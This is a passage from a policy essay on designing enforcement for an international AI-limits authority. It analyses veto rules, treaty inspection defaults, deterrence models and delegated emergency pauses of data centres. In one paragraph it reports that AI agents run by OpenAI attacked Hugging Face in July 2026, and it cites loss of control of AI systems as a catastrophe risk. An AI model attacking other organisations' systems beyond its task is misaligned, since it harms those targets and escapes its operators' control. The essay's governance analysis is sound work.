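American support was weak too. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, many officials wanted to keep the bomb because the army was shrinking, and they expected the American monopoly to last for years. Even with goodwill, any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would probably have exposed so many military secrets that the Soviet Union would have seen it as a threat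 to its survival. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had several separate problems, each of which would probably have been enough to make it fail.

If Baruch had dropped his demand on the veto, he would probably have removed an excuse for rejecting the plan but left the main obstacles in place. Zaidi and Dafoe think the demand had little strategic value because the only real sanction was the threat of war. A majority vote would not have weakened the Soviet army. This argument is strongest for violations by a great power. If a smaller state had seized a plant, the voting rule could have mattered a good deal, since the Security Council could have acted without the consent of that state's patron.

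### The Security Council veto and the duty to abstain

The Security Council still works much as it did in 1946. Decisions on anything other than procedure originally needed seven of eleven votes, including those of the permanent members, according to the text of Article 27 in a United Nations legal study. Since 1965 they have needed nine of fifteen. A permanent member can veto such a decision by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

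The UN's founders saw the veto as an improvement. In the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, every council member could block action, and the United States never joined. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) explains that the great powers would not accept a duty to enforce peace under decisions they opposed. When smaller states objected at the founding conference, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could defeat the veto only by destroying the Charter, and tore up his copy to make the point.

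By the end of 2025, permanent members of the UN Security Council had cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of these vetoes, and the United States cast 94. Many protected an ally. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, and the United States has used its veto most often on behalf of Israel. Changing the veto rule would require amending the UN Charter, and any of the five permanent members could block the amendment by refusing to ratify it.

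The Charter does contain one limit. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) lists four conditions that must all hold:

1. The decision is not procedural.
2. It falls under Chapter VI of the Charter, which deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes, or under Article 52(3), which deals with settlement through regional bodies.
3. There is a dispute.
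4. A member of the council is a party to it.

A permanent member of the UN Security Council may have to abstain when the council recommends a way to settle a dispute the member is party to. This duty doesn't apply to sanctions and military force, which come under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the member can still veto sanctions against itself.

Even the milder rule works only if members are willing to apply it. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council. Some lawyers argue that a decision to investigate normally falls under Chapter VI, so an accused member of the council would have to abstain. In November 2022 Russia asked the council to investigate its claims about American biological activities in Ukraine. The United States did not abstain, and voted against the proposal along with Britain and France. Only Russia and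 China voted in favour, so the proposal would have failed even if the United States had abstained. Ukraine had asked the council in 2014 to put the duty to abstain into practice, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an update to a guide on council procedure.

A duty to abstain could help an AI authority considerably if it also covered penalties. In the earlier model of five states, it would raise the chance of justified action against a member from zero under unanimity to 81.5%, even if all four other states still had to agree. But an ally of the target could still vote against action, and members could argue for weeks about who counts as a party to the dispute.

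### Treaties that change what happens by default

Several later agreements avoid this problem by changing which side needs the votes.

| Decision | If members reach no decision | What it takes to stop enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council sanctions | No sanctions | One permanent member's veto |
| Nuclear test-ban inspection | No inspection | 22 of 51 council members withhold approval |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | The inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 council members vote against it within 12 hours |
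| Iran snapback | Sanctions return | Nine Security Council votes to continue relief, and no veto |
| World Trade Organization ruling | The ruling takes effect | Every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject it |

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. Under Article IX, the 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if it judges the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Stopping it requires a three-quarters majority of all the council's members within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. An accused state therefore needs 31 other governments to vote to stop the inspection, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote to let it proceed.

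This rule helps meet the always requirement much more than the never requirement. In the earlier model, each state recognised an unjustified proposal 70% of the time. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the council, and the other 39 members each independently recognise an unjustified request at that rate, at least 31 of them would vote against an unjustified inspection only about 13% of the time, and the other 87% of unjustified inspections would go ahead.

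The convention makes up for this by limiting what the inspectors can see. The host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and negotiate over which rooms they enter, although it must make every reasonable effort to show that it isn't hiding a violation. It can also wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. A chemical plant may still hold traces after four and a half days, but the owner of a data centre could by then have stopped a prohibited training run and deleted its records. An AI authority would therefore need either faster access or monitoring equipment already on the site.

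No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and it risks a similar demand in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim innocence. Governments have preferred milder steps. In 2021, for example, 45 of them used another part of Article IX to put written questions to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can tell from the lack of requests.

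The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 makes it harder to start an inspection. Under Article IV, at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve one within 96 hours of a request. No single state has a veto, but 22 members can prevent an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. Under the earlier model's assumptions, an unjustified inspection would almost never get 30 votes. That result depends heavily on states voting independently, but in practice a large group of friendly governments might protect a violator.

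Once the council has approved an inspection, the inspectors must send it a progress report within 25 days, and they carry on unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to stop them. If they want to drill for radioactive samples, they need a new majority in favour. The treaty therefore requires a vote in favour before the two most intrusive steps, entering the country and drilling, but opponents can't end an inspection just by withholding their agreement. An AI authority could follow the same pattern by requiring one vote before inspectors enter a data centre and another before they copy a model, and letting the inspection continue by default in between.

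Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, no single state can veto an inspection, but this rule is untested because the treaty is not in force. Article XIV requires ratification by all 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors during the negotiations, so any one of them can keep inspections from starting by not ratifying. Several have not ratified, including the United States, China and India, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

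### The Iran snapback

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a permanent member of the Security Council could not use its veto to stop sanctions from returning. The council endorsed the agreement in Resolution 2231 and lifted its earlier sanctions. Under paragraphs 11 and 12, any participant that believed Iran was seriously breaking its commitments could notify the council. The council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, which any permanent member could veto. If no such resolution was adopted, six earlier sanctions resolutions would apply again.

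A permanent member could still use its veto, but only against the resolution Iran needed to keep sanctions lifted. Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions alone, and Russia could not use its veto to stop them. This made the procedure easier to abuse, because a participant only had to believe that there was a serious violation, and no neutral body had to confirm it. Russia and China accepted this in 2015, when they were bargaining over the whole agreement and any use of the snapback was still hypothetical.

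The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. Thirteen of the council's 15 members denied that it still counted as a participant. The council took no further action, and most governments acted as though the request had no effect. Even when a default is automatic, someone still has to decide whether a valid request has triggered it.

Britain, France and Germany, which were still participants, gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Neither resolution got the nine votes it needed, so nobody had to use a veto, and Security Council Report's count of vetoes in 2025 includes neither vote.

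Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the European governments had broken their own commitments and skipped the agreement's dispute procedure. On 18 October, when Resolution 2231 was due to end, they declared that it and all its restrictions had expired. The European Union had already reimposed its own sanctions, so governments were now applying different versions of the law. The UN also needed a committee and a panel of experts to monitor the restored sanctions. The Security Council normally fills such posts by consensus, which gave Russia and China a new way to obstruct.

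Access for inspectors did not improve either. Iran had agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency on 9 September to resume cooperation, but in November it declared the agreement void after the agency's board demanded more information. The snapback was only part of the reason, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June and Iran's relations with the agency had been poor since then. The snapback procedure stopped a veto from keeping the sanctions lifted, as its drafters intended, but it could not make Russia and China enforce them.

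### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

Under the trade system before 1995, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced this veto with reverse consensus, under which a measure takes effect unless all members agree to stop it. Its Dispute Settlement Understanding applies the rule to setting up a panel of judges, adopting the panel's report, adopting the result of any appeal, and authorising the winner to retaliate if the loser doesn't comply. Rulings take effect almost automatically because stopping one would require the winner's agreement, and members have never rejected a ruling in this way.

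For more than twenty years, the WTO treaty probably removed the veto over enforcement more successfully than any other global treaty. The United States and China both lost cases and could not block the rulings. But the treaty left appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, under the ordinary consensus rule, so any WTO member could prevent one. The court was supposed to have seven members serving four-year terms, and three had to hear each appeal.

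The United States opposed one judge's reappointment in 2016 and blocked every appointment from 2017. In December 2019 the court had one judge left and could no longer hear new appeals, and that judge's term ended a year later. American officials under several presidents had complained that the judges missed their deadlines and invented obligations governments had never agreed to. These complaints concern the never requirement. Reverse consensus had left a dissatisfied government with no realistic way to stop a ruling it considered abusive, so the United States used its renewal veto over the judges' terms as a shutdown veto over the whole court.

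The loss of the court also brought back the veto that reverse consensus had removed. Article 16.4 bars members from adopting a panel's report while an appeal is under way, so a government that loses can now block the ruling by appealing to a court with no judges. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel upheld a European complaint about its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did the same a month later with rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs. The European Union, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the agreement doesn't bind members that haven't joined it.

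### Vetoes over staff, money and compliance

A better default for appointments could have prevented the WTO's problem. Judges at the International Court of Justice stay in office until they are replaced, under Article 13 of its statute, so a deadlock leaves the old judges at work. An AI authority could apply the same rule to its inspectors and to the officials who decide whether a violation has occurred. But members who liked the existing officials could then keep them in office indefinitely by blocking their successors. A fixed limit on how long an official may stay on, followed by a majority vote on a successor, would reduce both risks.

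Members can also obstruct enforcement through the budget. In late 2019 the United States held up the WTO's budget until the other members agreed to cut spending on the Appellate Body. The WTO's founding agreement allows a two-thirds majority to adopt the budget, but members are used to acting by consensus and didn't want to outvote the largest contributor. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has been more willing to vote on its budget. But a majority can't make a member pay, so an AI authority that relied on one or two governments for most of its income would still be vulnerable.

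The chemical weapons organisation's members have also used a vote to get around a veto in the Security Council. In 2015 the Council created a joint team with the organisation to identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in late 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In June 2018 the organisation's members voted by 82 to 24 to let it identify attackers itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

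Syria's government still refused to cooperate with the new investigators. Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The members' vote in The Hague had ended Russia's ability to stop the investigation, but it could not force Syria to let inspectors into sites on its own territory.

The WTO has a similar weakness, since it can authorise retaliation but can't carry it out. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and the WTO authorised it to suspend American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year. The United States left the restrictions in place. The effect of retaliation depends on the size of the winner's economy, so a small state that won a case against a great power over AI would face the same problem.

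All of these defaults take effect in law and then need governments to act on them, whereas a chip would itself enforce the expiry of its licence.

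## Would an authority that can be blocked still deter defectors?

A government tempted to break the limits will compare what it stands to gain with what it expects to suffer. In the simplest account of deterrence, it holds back when

chance of detection × chance of enforcement × penalty > gain

The gain is how much more the state expects to get from breaking the limits than from keeping them. All four quantities are the state's own estimates, so an authority that would certainly act still won't deter a state that believes otherwise. Because the terms on the left multiply, a heavy penalty can make up for patchy inspection. But if a defector knows that it can block enforcement, the product is zero and no penalty will deter it.

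Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of detection is 80%, the penalty is 10 and the gain is 5. The chances of enforcement below come from the earlier model of five states voting. The last row assumes that half of all decisions come after the violation has finished, when they have no effect.

| Voting rule and target | Chance of enforcement | Expected penalty | Does the target hold back? |
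|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, target is not a member | 77.4% | 6.2 | Yes |
| Unanimity, target is a member that votes no | 0% | 0 | No |
| Four of five, target is a member that votes no | 81.5% | 6.5 | Yes |
| Four of five, same target, half of decisions too late | 40.8% | 3.3 | No |

An action veto therefore removes deterrence for the members that hold one and for any outsider that one of them would reliably protect. It does little harm to deterrence against other outsiders.

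A veto over inspections also lowers the chance of detection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let either the United States or China refuse a challenge inspection, but a rival could still learn what was at the site in other ways. Members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

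### Enforcement that comes too late

A sanction penalizes a defector even if it comes late, but it deters more if it comes in time to deny the defector its gain. If the penalty is 10 and the gain is 5, the chance that a defection is both detected and punished must exceed one-half to deter a defector that would keep its gain when caught, but only one-third if it would lose the gain.

Barnett points out that the authority would then have to watch even small clusters that could run a finished model, since there may be no way to confirm that its owner has deleted every copy. If the model also gave its owner a military advantage, other states might not dare to impose the penalty.

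The draft agreement sets short deadlines for this reason. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then calls an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. A state that asked for an explanation first could wait about six days for access, even if the council decided instantly.

Whether six days is too long depends on the size of the training run. The agreement would prohibit any run above 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand H100 chips working at half their peak speed would pass that limit in a little over two days, so a defector with a hidden cluster of that size could finish before inspectors arrived. But the drafters deliberately set the limit below the level they thought dangerous with 2025 methods. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster nearly eight months. If someone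 detected it early enough, there would be time for several rounds of argument before it finished.

Identifying who is responsible also takes time. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after it ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI could search its own records, while a foreign inspector would start with much less evidence and might face a government that disputed every finding. However, no treaty monitoring was in place, and a large training run is slower and more conspicuous than an intrusion, so the episode shows more about how fast AI agents can act than about how long a secret training run could stay hidden.

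### Aarne and Petrie's model of two rivals

If two rivals have agreed to limit AI development and one cheats, the other can penalize it by no longer complying, without any authority stepping in. Aarne and Petrie model this in an appendix to their report on chip rules, to test the objection that either side would always be tempted to cheat.

Their model has two major states or blocs. Each either keeps to the agreement or defects by secretly breaking it. Once one side detects a defection, it abandons the agreement too, and both race to build the most capable AI. Three quantities decide whether cheating pays:

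- *W* is the value of winning the race, measured against the value of the agreement, which they set at 1.
- *c* is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control of an AI system.
- *p* is the chance that the first side to defect goes on to win.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. A state that defects first can therefore expect *W* × (1 − *c*) × *p*, and neither side gains by cheating as long as

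*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1

Aarne and Petrie take *W* as 1.5 and *c* as 0.1. The left side is then 1.35*p*, so the agreement is stable if *p* is below 0.74. A government would need to believe its odds of winning were about three to one before cheating made sense. If the other side detects the violation at once, *p* should be near 0.5, because neither side has a lead. The longer the cheating goes unnoticed, the higher *p* is.

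The value of 1.5 is a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity might value winning at 2 to 10 times as much as the agreement, while one that cared only about keeping what it had would put the ratio near 1. For the risk of catastrophe, Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents were allowing for the possibility that governments would coordinate, so Aarne and Petrie assume the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race.

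Changing these inputs makes a large difference. The table gives the highest chance of winning at which cheating is still not worthwhile for a first defector.

| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe (*c*) | Highest safe chance of winning (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.11 |

Halving the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5% barely matters. Raising the value of winning from 1.5 to 2 matters a great deal, because even a slight head start then justifies cheating. At a value of 10, a state would cheat even if it expected to lose most of the time. At the other extreme, if the risk of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/*W*, which is a third when *W* is 1.5, cheating never pays, even for a state that is certain to finish first. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/*W*, which doesn't follow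 from their own inequality.)

In the model, each side punishes the other by resuming its own AI development, which requires no one's consent, so there is no vote to veto. A veto over inspections would still affect the result by giving a defector more time. If blocking an inspection raised the defector's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8, the expected value of cheating would rise from 0.81 to 1.08, and a stable agreement would become unstable. The net gain from cheating would be only 0.08, so even a small chance of a further penalty would restore stability, unless the defector could veto that penalty too.

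### How far to trust the model

Aarne and Petrie call the model simplistic but expect its general conclusion to hold in a more detailed version. Some of the simplifications make agreements look more stable than they would be. For example, the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, though most governments would prefer being conquered by humans to being destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the highest safe chance of winning under the basic assumptions would fall from 0.74 to 0.68.

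The conclusion that a high enough risk makes defection pointless is also unrealistic, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. A state with a commanding lead could slow down and use some of that lead to work on safety, which would lower the risk and make defection attractive again.

The model allows only two actions, keeping the agreement or breaking it. Real governments can do many things in between, such as refusing one inspection or quietly researching ways to tamper with chips, and vetoes are most useful to a defector for these intermediate actions. A rival is unlikely to abandon the whole agreement over one refused inspection, so the threat of a renewed race does little to deter the refusal. Even a small violation is hard to repair, because discovering one secret data centre makes everybody wonder whether there are others. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the offender could help repair the damage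 by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections.

A state that is well ahead may not want to join the agreement. With an 80% chance of winning, its expected payoff under the basic assumptions would be 1.08 from racing and 1 from the agreement. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the other side offered concessions that made the agreement worth at least 8% more to it.

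The United States and China can threaten each other with a race because each might win it. The same threat would mean little to a third country that had no prospect of winning and wanted one dangerous system for its own purposes. Deterring that country takes sanctions or force, so the voting rule matters again.

### Why verification alone may be more stable

Aarne and Petrie think a promise that others can verify would probably be more stable than binding chip rules, even though the rules look harder to break. If one side broke the promise, the other could respond at once, whereas under binding rules its own chips would hold it back. In their model, a quick response keeps the first defector's chance of winning close to 0.5.

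Under binding rules, a cheat's head start depends on how it escapes the controls. If it has to open and alter each chip by hand, progress will be slow, and others may notice. A flaw in the chips' software could free very many chips at once. Suppose a cheat has a 55% chance of winning under verification and an 80% chance under binding rules (both figures are invented). With the basic assumptions, the expected value of cheating is 0.74 under verification and 1.08 under binding rules.

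Aarne and Petrie would prefer binding rules in one situation. If a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of starting to cheat, even a quick response would be worthless, and only controls that prevented the violation would help. They don't find this plausible at present, assuming that monitoring works almost in real time. OpenAI took a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face, which casts some doubt on that assumption.

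The collapse of a verification agreement could also be much more dangerous. Both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for methods they had forbidden, and a race between them could be faster and more reckless than if there had never been an agreement. The model counts this as an advantage, because a more dangerous race gives states a stronger reason not to start one. But the inequality covers only whether a rational state would cheat, and leaves out what happens if a state cheats anyway through miscalculation or a change of government. An agreement that is slightly less likely to fail but far more dangerous when it does is not clearly better.

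The comparison weakens the case for giving an authority much power of its own. Between two equal rivals, a body that found violations quickly and reported them to both sides might deter cheating better than one that could lock chips, and neither side could stop the other from responding.

### Enforcement without a vote

Small states and outsiders remain a problem, and so does a major power that thinks it can win. The draft agreement deals with them by letting members enforce it themselves. Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions". These could include sabotaging its software, seizing its chips or bombing its data centres. The target can be a non-member, including a state that has left the agreement. Before leaving, a state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip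 clusters.

The attacking state does not need a council vote, but unless the matter is urgent, it must first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must use no more force than necessary, publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and stop once those conditions are met. The other members promise not to retaliate. The drafters made these rules explicit because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think it works better when everyone knows what to expect.

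*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains almost the same article. It was published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that calls for a halt to superintelligence research. The draft's council is very different, with 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. A majority could approve an inspection, so no single state could block one. The drafters evidently wanted states to be able to act alone even where none had a veto. A council of any design has no army and may act too slowly.

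The difference between the councils matters more after an attack, when each would review whether the force was justified. In the 15-member council, a majority could find against the attacker and call for sanctions. Under the agreement with the two-member council, decisions to act need consensus. If a finding of misuse counts as such a decision, either the United States or China could veto a finding against its own air strike, just as it could veto action against its own breach of the limits.

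Both drafts base the right to act on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, but the drafters argue that the speed and scale of the threat may require self-defence to begin before superintelligence exists. Members could agree among themselves to accept that reading, but a country that never joined would not have accepted it and would probably call an air strike made on that basis aggression. The reading would also be hard to confine to AI, since a government could apply similar reasoning to any technology it expected to become dangerous.

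The drafters cite three precedents: the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the Stuxnet software, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and tested a bomb, and the sanctions that followed did not end its programme. The drafters say that precedent proves only that governments can take such steps, not that the steps will work. The examples suggest that force is easiest to use against weaker states and that a veto mostly protects strong ones.

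### Threats of mutual sabotage

Major powers could also rely on threats without a treaty. Each would warn the others that it would sabotage a project to build superintelligence, and would leave its own projects open to sabotage.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain why such a threat might be believable even against a nuclear power. They assume, as supporters of an AI race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including a way to defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents. A rival would then see the project as a threat to its survival. It might judge that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, perhaps only by cyber means, carried less risk than letting the project finish. It would have to attack before the project was complete. In their view, a state could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand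 the stakes, didn't know about the project or expected to win the race themselves.

Making the threat more believable also makes war more likely. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the AI risks that could kill at least 100 million people. They think such a war is especially plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to dominate the others. A defender may also respond to the threat by hiding or fortifying its data centres, which makes sabotage harder and detection less certain.

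The agreement deliberately leaves out a simpler form of mutual threat, in which American and Chinese officials would install switches inside each other's chip clusters so that either government could permanently disable the other's machines. Neither would need to win a vote or send bombers. But permanent damage from a false alarm would be an expensive mistake, and a government that expected the other to press its switch would have a reason to press first.

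All of these arrangements remove the veto by letting any single state decide, which is the loosest possible voting rule. In the earlier model, each of five states has a 30% chance of judging an unjustified action to be justified. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, compared with a 0.24% chance that all five do. A government would presumably be more careful about bombing a neighbour than about casting one vote among five. But even if each state made the mistake only 5% of the time, at least one would make it in 23% of cases.

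Outside enforcement therefore restores deterrence mainly against states too weak to retaliate, and it brings back the unilateral force that the authority was meant to replace. A treaty is still better than no rules, because it defines violations in advance, produces evidence that several governments can examine, and obliges an attacker to announce when it will stop. Enforcement against a nuclear power may remain unlikely even without a veto, since the enforcer must be willing to risk war.

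### Does a shared fear make enforcement unnecessary?

Katzke and Futerman think that much of this machinery may be unnecessary. People who argue for strong enforcement usually treat an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject this view, illustrate it with payoffs of 3 for each state if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A state gains 1 by cheating on one that holds back, so deterring it requires an expected penalty of more than 1.

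Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma instead. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The racing state's payoff is low because it might still start a war, lose control of its system or see its own political order collapse. Cheating while the other state holds back therefore lowers a state's payoff from 10 to 2, so the gain in the deterrence condition is negative and no penalty is necessary.

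A state in this position races only if it thinks the other will. With these payoffs, holding back is better if the other state is at least 11% likely to do the same, so monitoring could miss a good deal and still be adequate. The payoffs are illustrative, and different ones would change the percentage. Katzke and Futerman also expect monitoring to be fairly easy, since a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They accept that monitoring would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

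If they are right, members of an authority could keep strong vetoes with little downside, because none of them would want to build what the authority exists to prevent. The always requirement would matter much less, and designers could concentrate on preventing abuse.

Their argument still relies partly on the threat of force. They write that the "specter" of conflict with rivals may be enforcement enough, so their states are held back partly by fear of attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and they disagree with him mainly about how often anyone would need to carry out the threat.

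Fear of extinction may not be enough by itself, either. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, an outcome it considers equally disastrous. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. They answer that verification can reduce the 20% and that the dangers of war and political collapse at home add to the 10%, but both points depend on what leaders believe.

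Leaders may not share those beliefs. Barnett expects disagreement about how risky a given model would be, and thinks the temptation will be strongest for systems that automate AI research, because their danger is less obvious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. It calls for military force to be available, partly to deal with governments that wrongly think a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them. Such a government would see a large gain and little risk, so the argument from shared fear would not apply to it. If it held a veto, the authority could not deter it, even if every other member was afraid.

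## Can emergency action be delegated in advance and still be stopped?

A member with a veto can protect a violation by delaying the vote until the violation is over. One compromise would let the authority's staff take limited, reversible steps at once, under rules that members had agreed in advance. Members would then vote on whether to continue them, so a defector would gain much less by stalling. Lasting or forcible steps would still need wide consent.

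Eisenhower delegated the power to use nuclear weapons for a similar reason, but nobody could have taken back a weapon once a commander had fired it. If the authority wrongly pauses a data centre for three days, its member states have a much better chance of correcting the mistake.

### Matching the evidence to the action

The easier a step is to undo, the less evidence the authority needs before taking it. Suppose that acting on a false alarm does harm *F*, that failing to act on a true one does harm *M*, and that the alarm has a probability *q* of being true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *q* × *M*. If acting would fully prevent the violation, the authority should act when

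*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed violation would do 99 times as much harm as a needless three-day pause, a pause is justified whenever the chance of a violation is above 1%. If bombing an innocent site would do as much harm as missing a violation, the authority should be more than 50% sure before it bombs. In practice, members would probably want the chance to be well above 1% even for a pause, because they would soon stop supporting an authority that was nearly always wrong.

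Some steps that look mild are hard to undo. Inspectors can't forget a trade secret they have seen. Stopping a computer seems more drastic than an inspection, but a paused training run can usually resume close to where it stopped because developers save copies of the model along the way.

| Step | What members can reverse | Possible approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Order the owner to keep its records | Almost everything | A duty officer |
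| Pause training for 72 hours | The pause, but not the lost time | A duty officer, then a majority to extend it |
| Inspect the site | Future access, but not what inspectors have learned | A majority, or the host's agreement |
| Impose trade penalties | The penalties, but not the lost sales | A large majority |
| Erase a model or destroy chips | Little or nothing | Nearly every member except the target |

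### The terms of a limited delegation

Members would have to settle at least six terms before giving anyone this power. The examples below are for a council of five states.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two independent kinds of evidence, such as satellite images and electricity records, of a large cluster that is missing from the register |
| Permitted action | Pausing training at that site, while finished models keep running |
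| Duration | 72 hours |
| Extension | Three of the five members vote for another 30 days |
| Halt | Three members vote to end the pause, or inspectors find no violation |
| Review | A separate panel publishes its findings within 60 days, and the authority compensates an owner it wrongly stopped |

This trigger depends on a good register. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to keep one covering chip factories, AI chips and data centres. They also expect national intelligence agencies to tell that body about attempts to evade the rules. Outsiders can check whether an entry is missing, whereas the duty officer would have to decide what a trigger such as "a serious threat" meant.

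If a single member could halt a pause, a defector would halt the one imposed on it. Requiring three votes prevents this, even if the defector has one ally. The time limit protects an innocent target better than the halting vote does, because the pause expires without the target having to persuade anyone.

Applying the time limit to chips is harder. The authority could send them a stop order that expired after 72 hours, but a defector could avoid it by disconnecting its chips from the network. Withholding a daily licence would stop even disconnected chips. But somebody would then have to issue a new licence to end the pause, and the officer who started it might refuse.

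One solution is to let any three of the five members issue a licence themselves. If three had voted to extend the pause, the other two would be too few to restart the chips. But if members failed to act, the pause would legally end while the chips stayed off.

### Advance delegation in cyber defence

Feaver and Geers asked in 2017 whether American cyber commanders should receive the kind of advance authority Eisenhower gave. They found that nuclear and cyber attacks can both happen very fast and surprise the defender, and that both involve technology few political leaders understand. A cyber attack may do its damage before a commander has collected any evidence, so software might have to respond automatically. Attackers also keep inventing new methods, which makes it hard to list in advance the situations in which a commander may act.

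Feaver and Geers nevertheless recommend caution, for two reasons. The victim of a cyber attack often can't tell who is attacking, whereas ballistic missiles "have a return address". The effects of cyber attacks are also usually smaller than those of nuclear weapons, and often temporary. They conclude that any advance authority should probably be for defence, and that even this may be unnecessary, since network administrators can already block hostile traffic.

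In 2008, American officials found malicious code on the networks of the military command responsible for the Middle East. They suspected a foreign intelligence agency but couldn't establish which one. The code had arrived on a flash drive, so the Pentagon banned flash drives in its forces worldwide, which it could do without knowing who was responsible.

For more serious attacks, Feaver and Geers describe escalating steps. Defenders would first discard the hostile traffic. If that failed, they might stop only the malicious program on the attacking computer, then shut down the whole computer, and in extreme cases attack it physically. They would need to firmly identify the attacker before any significant retaliation. An AI authority could follow the same principle. To pause a suspicious data centre, it would need to know where the chips are, but not who ordered the training or why.

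The comparison with cyber defence is weak in several ways. Blocking traffic on one's own network has little effect on others, while pausing a data centre interferes with someone else's property, probably in another country. Speed is also a weaker reason for delegation when a training run takes months, unless the authority discovers it near the end. But the case against delegation in cyber defence rests partly on the damage being limited and temporary. A dangerous AI model might cause much greater and more permanent harm, which strengthens the case for acting early.

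Member governments, rather than the staff, would also need to keep control of an AI authority's delegated powers, which would be difficult. Feaver and Geers treat the equivalent, civilian control, as a third aim of nuclear command, alongside always and never. In the United States, one president can take back authority delegated to commanders, although Feaver and Geers think even this would be difficult in a fast-moving crisis. With an AI authority, five governments would first have to agree to take it back. Delegation may also spread. During the Cold War it extended beyond defensive weapons, and Feaver and Geers think this is even more likely to happen with cyber weapons because they seem less dangerous.

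### The War Powers Resolution

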